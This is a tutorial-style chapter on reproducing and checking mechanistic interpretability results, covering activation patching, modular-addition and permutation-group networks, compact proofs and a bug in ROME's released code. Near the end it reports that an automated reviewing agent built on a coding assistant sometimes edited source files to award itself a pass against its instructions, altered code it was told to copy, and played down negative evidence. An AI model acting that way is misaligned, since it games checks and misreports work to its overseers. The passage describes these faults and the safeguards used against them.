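The templates and name lists allow a reader to generate similar sentences, but not the 100 sentences behind the figure. How much this matters depends on how widely the effects vary across sentences. Suppose patching a certain head changes the logit difference by −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across sentences. The average over 100 sentences then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so in roughly one new sample in six, the head's average would be positive and its cell would change colour. The strong heads would look the same in every sample, so a reader who compared only the darkest cells would miss the problem.

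A seed reproduces the same prompts only if the version of the random number generator and the order in which the program draws names stay the same. Anyone with the saved prompt file can regenerate this heat map without the seed, because patching involves no random choices. The seed is still useful for checking how the prompts were sampled, and in a study that trains a dictionary, it also affects the result.

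The prompt file should include the token IDs as well as the text. TransformerLens by default adds a beginning-of-text token to the start of each prompt. The GPT-2 example in nnsight doesn't, so "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes ten tokens, all from the sentence. Attention heads in GPT-2 often attend heavily to the first token, so the extra token can change their outputs. Someone who copies the sentences into another library may therefore run a different experiment.

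### Record precision and hardware

Researchers often run large models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit is about 20 and patching a head changes it by 0.05, the stored value may stay the same or jump by 0.125. Cells in the heat map that show small effects would then contain mostly rounding error. GPT-2 small can run in 32-bit precision on almost any machine, so there is little reason to use a 16-bit format for it.

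Repeating a run on the same graphics card doesn't guarantee identical numbers either. The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies between runs. The PyTorch setting `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects repeatable versions of these operations where they exist and raises an error where they don't, but it can slow the program down.

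For the heat map, such differences are usually too small to see. They matter more when a model generates text, because one different token changes everything after it. They can also change a list of the ten most important heads if two heads are nearly tied for tenth place. An author who reports such a list should save the scores it came from.

Jacopin sets a good example of how much to record. He names his graphics card and software, and lists the commands, running times and feature identifiers in an appendix. His comparison with circuit-tracer showed a maximum relative error of about one part in a million, so readers have some idea of how large a mismatch would be suspicious. One of his headline probabilities changed, and explaining why would have been very hard without the software versions.

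### Separate the experiment from the plot

Each figure should have its own script, which reads saved numbers and plots them. Figures made in notebooks are harder to regenerate, because cells can be run in any order and a figure may depend on a variable from a cell that was later deleted. For the heat map, `run_patching.py` writes the table of effects and `plot_heatmap.py` plots it. The plotting script should also fix the ends of the colour scale. If the software picks them automatically, one head with an extreme effect can make all the others look pale.

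The table should contain the result for every sentence, not just the 144 averages. It has 14,400 rows and takes a few megabytes at most. With it, a reader on a laptop can recompute the averages, look for outliers, or do the division for each sentence instead of on the means, without running the model.

Jacopin's study shows how useful such a table can be later. He had saved the results of an earlier experiment that injected rhyme features at every position of a prompt. Without repeating any interventions, he used these results to check whether his new finding held more widely. The files covered 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 the effect was largest at the final token. In the 29 combinations where the largest value fell on a newline, the whole profile was almost flat.

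Interactive figures, such as those in the rhyme study by Lindsey and colleagues, also need a table of the plotted values. A reader can hover over a point to see its value, but collecting thousands of values this way isn't practical, and the web page may stop working.

Saved activations are hardly worth including in this example. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with an output of 64 numbers, which makes 9,216 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, the activations for 100 sentences of 16 tokens take up about 59 megabytes. Saving the activations from the three-name sentences would spare a reader only 100 of the 14,600 runs, and the reader would still need the model for the rest.

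Saved activations are much more useful when collecting them takes most of the compute. A reader can retrain a small classifier on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model using an ordinary computer, provided the authors saved them. Saved activations are also more useful for experiments on a remote service such as NDIF, because the authors don't control the software or hardware and can't be sure that the model will stay available.

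### Test it on a clean machine

Authors can find out what a release is missing by testing it in a fresh container or on a rented machine. Their own computers are a poor place to test because they already contain the right files, passwords and settings. Ideally, a colleague who didn't write the code should follow the README without help.

Access keys are a common problem because authors who set theirs up long ago may forget that other people need them too. Downloading the weights of some models, including Llama and Gemma, requires accepting a licence and using a personal Hugging Face token. NDIF also requires a key. The README should mention both, and the authors should check that the release doesn't contain their own keys.

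Readers on Python 3.8 or 3.9 have to install version 2 of TransformerLens, so they can't follow instructions written for version 3. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight has separate files for Windows, macOS and Linux, and for each Python version from 3.10 to 3.14. PyPI publishes a checksum for each file, a short code computed from its contents. A lock file can include these checksums so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

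When the scripts finish, the authors should compare the new table with the saved one instead of judging the heat map by eye. A test that requires identical numbers will fail on a different graphics card for harmless reasons. For GPT-2 in 32-bit precision, a tolerance of 0.001 in the logit difference would be generous, and a larger gap would need explaining.

### Archive a permanent copy

The owner of a GitHub repository can rename, change or delete it after a paper links to it. TransformerLens started as EasyTransformer in Nanda's personal account and now belongs to a separate organisation. SAELens has moved from Joseph Bloom's account to Decode Research. GitHub usually redirects old addresses, but a redirect stops working if the original owner creates a new repository with the old name.

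Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, keeps copies of public repositories and gives each copy an identifier computed from its contents. Any change to a file produces a different identifier, so a reader can tell whether the archived code is the version the paper cites. Authors should archive the version they tested on the clean machine and print its identifier in the paper. Large files such as trained dictionaries need a data repository instead, for instance Zenodo, which assigns each deposit a permanent DOI. The README should give the DOI and a checksum for every large file.

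## Making results on small models checkable

Besides regenerating the figures, a reader can retrain a small enough network with many seeds, test it on every possible input, read its weights directly, and sometimes prove that an explanation of it is right. A reader can do almost none of this with GPT-2 small. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts and about $10^{47}$ ten-token ones. Wang and colleagues could only score their IOI circuit on a sample of sentences.

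### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Judging by its dimensions, the transformer has about 227,000 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. It memorised the training pairs early but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

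Nanda and colleagues argue that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, adding 1 means turning through the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the sum. With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ for the two angles, the school formulas for adding angles give
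$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B.$$
3. The output weights compare the sum with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $C = w_k c$:
$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C.$$
4. The network adds up the results from all its circles, with a weight $\alpha_k$ for each, to get the logit of $c$.

This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so

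$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,35,41,42,52\}} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1, but on a single circle some wrong answers can score almost as high. For 100 + 20, where the right answer is 7, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14. But it scores −0.990 on the circle with frequency 35, so with equal weights the two scores add up to about 0.01 for the wrong answer and 2 for the right one.

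(The paper's first statement of the cosine identity has $\cos(w_k a)$ twice where the second should be $\cos(w_k b)$. A reader can catch this misprint with a calculator, unlike the wrong range for Anthropic's starting weights.)

A reader can check part of this explanation without running the network. If the output weights use only sines and cosines at five frequencies, ten directions should be enough to describe the matrix that leads from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues approximated the matrix using those ten directions, and the residual had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. The explanation fits the neurons less well. A single-frequency formula explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of them, which leaves 79 without a good description. Replacing the 433 with their formulas raised the network's loss by only 3%.

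### Removing every other frequency

Anyone with the weights can test the formula. For a fixed answer $c$, the network's logits on all possible questions fill a 113-by-113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 wave patterns. If Nanda and colleagues are right, the patterns at the five key frequencies should be enough. A network that had only memorised answers would probably need patterns of every frequency.

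The experimenter runs the network on every pair, transforms the logits, sets all but 40 patterns to zero (eight remain for each key frequency), transforms back and computes the loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect loss is zero, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.73. The unmodified network had a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. With only the key frequencies left, the loss fell to $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the other patterns were slightly harmful noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies made the loss much higher.

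Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on four more networks that differed only in the seed.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Normal loss | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | $2.07 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.5 | $5.7 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | $2.10 \times 10^{-7}$ | 11 | $6.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | $2.05 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.7 | $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
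| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | $2.33 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.8 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

All five networks passed, each with its own frequencies, so a finding like "this network uses frequency 14" is true of only one set of weights. Many networks are needed to support a claim about the training process, such as "networks trained this way add by rotating on a few circles." Five is a modest number. If 20% of networks learned some other method, five runs would miss it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), while 20 runs would miss it about 1% of the time.

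### What to release when the training is part of the claim

Nanda and colleagues released an annotated notebook with their code and instructions for downloading checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Both the training script and the checkpoints matter for a study like this, because readers can train new networks with the script but may not be able to recreate the published one, even from the same seed. Small rounding differences can grow over 40,000 updates, and the network might then use other frequencies.

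The intermediate checkpoints matter because the paper also explains grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network memorised the training pairs in its first 1,400 passes and then gradually built the rotation method until about pass 9,400, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. That loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution. They saw this by applying the frequency test throughout training, which a reader with only the final weights can't do. Storing the checkpoints is practical, since each takes less than a megabyte at four bytes per weight, and 400 take about 360 megabytes.

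The seed in this study determines the starting weights and which pairs, about 3,830 of them, go into the training set. It is safer to save the list of pairs as well, for the same reason as with the IOI prompts. The analysis code should find the key frequencies itself, because a script with 14 and 35 hard-coded will wrongly report failure on a retrained network. Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in the output weights, so the code also has to record the cutoff they used. A table of all the runs should include any that never learned the task.

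### The clock and the pizza

Retraining with new seeds doesn't test what happens under other training settings. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the models used attention. The models ranged from a standard transformer to one that gave every position the same fixed attention. The models at both extremes reached 100% accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms. They call the rotation method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, and the new one the Pizza.

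The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, whereas the Clock has to multiply coordinates.

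The method fails when two numbers sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This weakness appears in the formula for the logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles helps, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

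After isolating each circle in that network, they compared the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock might well have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise. A Pizza network should pass the frequency test for the Clock, so that test wouldn't have exposed the mistake either. The Pizza formula's extra factor averages $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, and its variation produces waves at other frequencies. Removing those waves leaves roughly 0.64 times the Clock's logits.

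Zhong and colleagues instead used two measures that distinguish the formulas. The first tests whether the correct logit depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low for the Pizza. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention. The second compares the output's sensitivity to the two inputs, which is equal for the Pizza and generally unequal for the Clock. Across many runs, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention got stronger, and wider networks switched later. Many networks learned neither formula. Among networks that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four had clearly circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other networks unexplained.

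McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these two algorithms are really versions of one general procedure. In this procedure, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. They compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. They also find that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

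A later paper from some of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had put on GitHub, and examined what goes into the MLP neurons. For a neuron with frequency $k$ this is approximately

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi) + \cos(w_k b + \phi') .$$

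If $\phi = \phi'$, the expression equals $\cos\phi\,(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b) - \sin\phi\,(\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b)$. The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza networks that were downloaded, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency group. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

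Using the original checkpoints strengthens their case, because nobody can object that they trained a different kind of network. But the values of 0.17 and 0.85 that Zhong and colleagues measured are also real, and the two networks do treat distant pairs differently. The disagreement is partly about how much two networks must share to count as running the same algorithm. Either way, the Clock explanation, which was based on one architecture, was less secure than it looked in early 2023.

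The choice of analysis can also make a network look more complicated than it is. Researchers who studied networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime found waves of every frequency and no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5 = 5$, so multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents. With a transform based on the exponents, only a few frequencies remain. Published checkpoints let later researchers try such a transform on the original network.

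### A dispute over permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements into a third in which every element can be undone. Composing permutations is another. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another gives the same result as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this group $S_5$ and write the combination of $x$ and $y$ as $x \star y$. A network that learns the operation has to produce the correct output for 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs.

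In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation idea to groups like this. Each permutation $x$ corresponds to a matrix $\rho(x)$, just as a step around the circle corresponds to a rotation, and these matrices together are called a representation. In their account, the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate $z$. The score for each $z$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(x \star y \star z^{-1})$, which is largest when $z$ is the right answer.

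Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed a different algorithm. In it, each neuron corresponds to a set of permutations called a coset, such as the 24 that move object 2 to position 4. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the correct answer is in the set. When the answer is outside the set, the neuron can fire, which raises the scores of candidates outside the set. With enough neurons, the correct answer alone has the highest score.

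Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, retrained such networks and found structure that both teams had overlooked. They confirmed that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and then looked at which combinations. The weights turned out to come from a small set of vectors that the group permutes. In the simplest case for $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and rearranging the five objects rearranges the five points. For every pair of points $b$ and $b'$, the network has at least one neuron. Together these neurons give the candidate $z$ the score

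$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(g)\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b - b')\big], \qquad g = x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1},$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. The permutation $g$ leaves everything in place exactly when $z = x \star y$.

One can work out on paper why this picks the right answer. For unit vectors, $b^\top \rho(g) b'$ is 1 if $g$ moves the point $b'$ onto $b$, and −1/4 otherwise. Substituting these values gives

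$$f = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b,\,b'} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b-b')\big] - \frac{5}{4}\sum_{b'} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(\rho(g)b' - b')\big].$$

The first sum is the same for every candidate. The second is zero for the right answer. If no two points have the same position along $a$, any wrong answer must move some point further along $a$, which makes the second sum positive and the score lower.

This also explains what both earlier teams saw. The permutations that move a given object to a given position form a coset. They all send the object's point to the same place, so a neuron built from that point treats them alike. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The new account also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments, networks learned one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size.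 According to Wu and colleagues, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

Released code seems to have played little part in settling this dispute. Wu and colleagues say their discovery started from networks they trained themselves. The task is a multiplication table and the architecture fits in one equation, so they could get nearly everything they needed to build the same kind of network from the earlier papers. They published code for their own experiments through a link that hid their names from peer reviewers. In the Clock and Pizza dispute, by contrast, the released checkpoints were important because the dispute was partly about what particular trained networks do.

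### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test of their explanation that didn't depend on anybody's judgement. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A program that guarantees the accuracy with less computation has to exploit some regularity in the network. The record of such a program's steps is a compact proof, an approach Wu and colleagues take from Gross and colleagues (2024). Their program works as follows:

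1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find its margin, the amount by which the right answer beats the best wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can depart from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

The explanation saves work in the second step. The idealised score depends only on $g$, so the margin is the same for every pair and can be established with a single run of the idealised network.

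Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Trying every pair by brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The gap widens for larger groups because the time for brute force grows with the cube of the number of elements and the time for the proof with the square.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. The average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks didn't match the explanation. The vector $a$ varied between neurons in some, and some pairs of points had no neuron in others. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without these defects was 91.7%. So the explanation covers about half of the networks trained on this one task. Without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might have claimed it for all of them, because every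 network they examined had the neuron-level properties that the two earlier teams had reported.

Wu and colleagues report that they couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. They wrote a similar program based on cosets, but it could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. In the coset account, a neuron's inputs cancel on a certain set, but weights can satisfy that in many ways, some of which would give wrong answers. The guarantee had to hold for the worst of them. The account by Chughtai and colleagues leaves the matrix multiplication inside the ReLU neurons as a black box, so it doesn't specify how an idealised network would perform it.

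A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have computed a lower guarantee than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires additional choices. But passing ablation tests is also weak evidence for the account. Stander and colleagues had supported it by intervening on neurons. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that could not be using cosets as described, and the results still favored the coset account.

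### Data and networks with a known answer

Researchers who make their own data can check a method's output against the correct answer. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun did this at Conjecture, an AI safety company, in an early study of sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial activations by adding up a few known features at a time, then checked whether the autoencoder recovered those features. The method worked on these activations but gave poorer results on real language models.

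Conjecture's code was proprietary, so another group rewrote the experiment, published its own version, and put each of its figures beside the original. One figure showed how closely the recovered features matched the true ones, measured as each true feature's cosine similarity with the nearest recovered feature (1 means the same direction), averaged over all true features. Another showed the number of dead neurons. The last compared each dictionary with larger ones, a check that also works on real models because it doesn't require the true features. The group reproduced this last figure only in part, because it used at most two larger dictionaries for each comparison and had none for the largest dictionary, which left one row empty.

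Sharkey answered the group's questions and another researcher supplied some of the data-generating code, which made even a toy experiment easier to rebuild. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the toy result, and Bricken went on to co-lead *Towards Monosemanticity*. Several people had therefore confirmed that the method worked on a problem with a known answer before Anthropic reported features in a language model, where there was no known answer to check against.

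Researchers can also test methods on networks whose circuits are already known. Tracr compiles such networks, but researchers must first agree on how to isolate the circuit, and the weights look quite unlike trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is meant to provide known circuits with more realistic weights. Its networks are trained by gradient descent to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen components and to keep the other components from affecting the output. One of them implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. A team can test a new circuit-finding method on these networks before applying it to a model whose circuits are unknown.

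### When several explanations fit

Testing every input doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Suppose an invented network takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and has to output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

The output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$, and anything above 1/4 counts as 1. If an experimenter sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero, $h_1$ and $h_2$ still get all four possible inputs right by computing whether at least one bit is on but not both. If the experimenter sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero instead, $h_3$ and $h_4$ also get every input right, by computing whether either bit exceeds the other. The two circuits share no neurons and use different rules.

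A stricter test, requiring the outputs to match exactly, helps here. Each pair of neurons produces only half of the full network's output, so a researcher who applies this test will conclude that the network uses both pairs. But researchers could still disagree about what to call the parts. The neuron $h_1$ outputs 0, 1 or 2, and one could describe it as counting the bits or as checking whether any are on. Méloux and colleagues argue in another 2025 paper that this problem may be fundamental. As Lan and colleagues summarise it, several circuits or abstract descriptions can match the same behaviour equally well. An author can respond by searching a small network for rival circuits and reporting any that score as well as the proposed one.

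### Carrying a result over to larger models

A result that passes every check on a small network may still be weak evidence about a large one. Nanda and colleagues warn that their network solves a single task with a single circuit, that their measures apply only to that task, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Larger models have more and bigger circuits.

The third step of the program by Wu and colleagues puts a worst-case upper limit on the explanation's total error, so unexplained neurons can also make a proof's guarantee useless even when they make little difference in practice. This already happened with the coset explanation in networks with one hidden layer. In IOI, the proposed circuit leaves most of GPT-2 small's heads and all its MLPs unexplained, so a worst-case limit would probably be far larger than the logit difference of 3.56.

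## Checking a study whose code is public

Most published studies can't be checked by proof or exhaustive testing, so a reader who doubts a claim about GPT-2 or Llama has to work with what the authors put online, usually a repository of scripts, some data and links to the weights. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

1. List the paper's main claims and find the script or notebook behind each.
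2. Run those scripts on a copy of the repository, starting from a clean installation.
3. Compare the new numbers with the printed ones, and the data with the paper's description of it.
4. Read the code for the intervention and the scoring next to the equations.
5. Repeat the analysis on a network or dataset where the effect should be absent.
6. Write the central experiment again without using the authors' code.
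7. Test the claim on other prompts and other models.

### Claims, scripts and data

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues followed most of these steps to check a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. Ortu and colleagues gave language models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and studied what determines whether the model copies "Google" from the prompt or recalls "Apple".

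The public code was spread over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they ran. Before checking four claims, Dotsinski and colleagues merged the branches, translated the plotting code from R to Python, and fixed coding errors that made results differ from the published ones.

| Claim by Ortu and colleagues | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|
| The recalled fact is encoded at the subject ("iPhone") and the copied word at its own position ("Google") | Held for the copied word. For the fact, it held in the early layers of GPT-2 small but not in Pythia 6.9B, where the original figures don't support it either. |
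| Attention layers influence the outcome more than MLPs | Held. In GPT-2 small, the largest attention contributions were about 1.3 and the largest MLP contributions about 0.7. |
| A few heads settle the outcome, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copied word | Held in both models |
| The pattern is the same in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B | Held, with smaller effects spread over more layers in Pythia |

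The most surprising fault was in the data. Ortu and colleagues wrote that they had kept only prompts that the model completes correctly when the "Redefine" sentence is absent. Dotsinski and colleagues ran the prompts and found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia but only 5,179 of 10,000 for GPT-2 small. In nearly half the GPT-2 small prompts, the true fact wasn't the model's first choice even without that sentence, so it is unclear what the copied word was competing against. This check takes only a few lines of code. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, and the main findings held.

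Looking for the script behind each claim also shows which scripts are missing. Bai and colleagues examined the repository of a study on erasing concepts from language models. That study reports experiments with probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations) and tests of how well the erasure withstands attacks, but the repository contained code for neither. In the repository of another study, on how models track characters' beliefs, a notebook wouldn't open because the file lacked its closing brackets.

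### What an automated reviewer found

Bai and colleagues found these faults while testing MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer they built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It reads a study's report and code, runs the code, and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no items under three headings.

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, and do the authors justify their choices and report error bars or statistical tests?
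- Reproducibility: does each block of code run and do what the description says? Can a fresh session of the agent, without access to the report, get the same numbers to within 5%?
- Generalizability: does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new example? The agent has up to three attempts at finding suitable ones.

One evaluation covered 30 studies. AI agents produced 20 of them. Ten of those repeated known results, such as the IOI circuit and the modular addition network, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. Human researchers wrote the remaining ten studies. Over 90% of all the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

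Neither figure is a failure rate for published papers. AI agents produced two thirds of the studies, and a study counted if it failed a single checklist item, even if the only fault was a duplicated block of code. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the items on average, slightly more than the agents' 75% to 76%.

Three of the paper's authors judged the same studies with the same checklists, one judge per study, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and reported 51 that the judges had not. The agent and the judges agreed on more than 80% of the checklist items. When the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and the agent marked far too many items as failed.

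The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Two judges who each passed three quarters of the items at random would agree on 62.5% of them ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$), so 80% is a moderate improvement on chance. MechEvalAgent also reviewed every study three times and failed an item if any run did, while each human judge reviewed it once. When Bai and colleagues used the majority verdict of the three runs instead, agreement rose to 89.4%. Some of the 51 extra problems are differences of interpretation. For instance, the agent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the judges didn't, and they agreed on that item in only 30% to 40% of cases.

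One set of numbers in the paper doesn't add up. An appendix gives the average number of problems per study that only the agent found as 1.57 for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalizability. Over 30 studies, that makes 137 problems, not 51. The agent and the judges together found 67 + 20 + 51 = 138, so the averages probably count every problem and are mislabeled.

One AI-written study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), a limit that the report never mentioned and the human judge missed. Another AI-written study claimed that its results strongly supported a circuit for IOI, although the circuit alone had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly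 higher logit.

Running the code can also clear a study of suspicion. A judge criticised one AI agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without explanation, but the code showed that the program switches only if the intended model fails to load. The judges also caught problems the agent missed. For example, a report presented an effect of 0.13 as an average over several tasks when it came from the translation task alone.

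Human judges took 3.35 hours on average to check a human-written repository, and MechEvalAgent took about one hour, but it needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files so it could award a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy code and run it exactly, it occasionally changed the copy or ran only selected functions. It also tended to play down negative evidence when an instruction was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes, which nearly solved the editing problem. Anyone who uses a coding agent for this work should take the same precautions and then read the code it ran.

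### Code that differs from its equation

A program can run without errors, reproduce every number in the paper, and still compute something other than the published formula. This happened with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in a 2022 study of where GPT models store facts. ROME changes one of these facts, such as who is president of the United States, by editing one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP.

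The method treats the matrix as a lookup table. The activation that represents the subject is the key $k$, and multiplying it by $W$ gives a value that leads the model to the answer. To install a new answer, ROME first finds a value $v$ that produces it and then changes $W$ so that the key leads to $v$. The key should work in any context, so the paper uses an average $\bar k$ over several copies of the text, each with different random words in front. The update is

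$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - W\bar k)\,\bar k^\top C^{-1}}{\bar k^\top C^{-1}\bar k},$$

where $C$ is a matrix computed from many other keys, which helps to leave other facts alone. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $\bar k$ cancels the fraction and gives exactly $v$.

ROME usually worked, but certain edits wrecked the model, which would then repeat a single word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause in the mathematics and found none. They then read the released code and saw that it computes

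$$\hat W_{\text{code}} = W + \frac{(v - W k_0)\,\bar k^\top C^{-1}}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k_0},$$

where $k_0$ is the key for the bare text with nothing in front. The code uses the averaged key in some places and the bare key in others.

Ordinary tests didn't reveal this because multiplying $\hat W_{\text{code}}$ by $k_0$ also gives exactly $v$. The edit therefore works on the bare prompt, which is the prompt the standard test uses. In 5,000 separate edits of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the released code made the new fact more probable than the old one 99.92% of the time.

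The denominator in the published formula has the same vector on both sides of $C^{-1}$, which makes it always positive. The code uses two different vectors, so its denominator can come close to zero. For example, if $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar k = (1, 0)$ and $k_0 = (0.02, 1)$, the published denominator is 1 and the code's is 0.02, so the code makes a change roughly 50 times too large.

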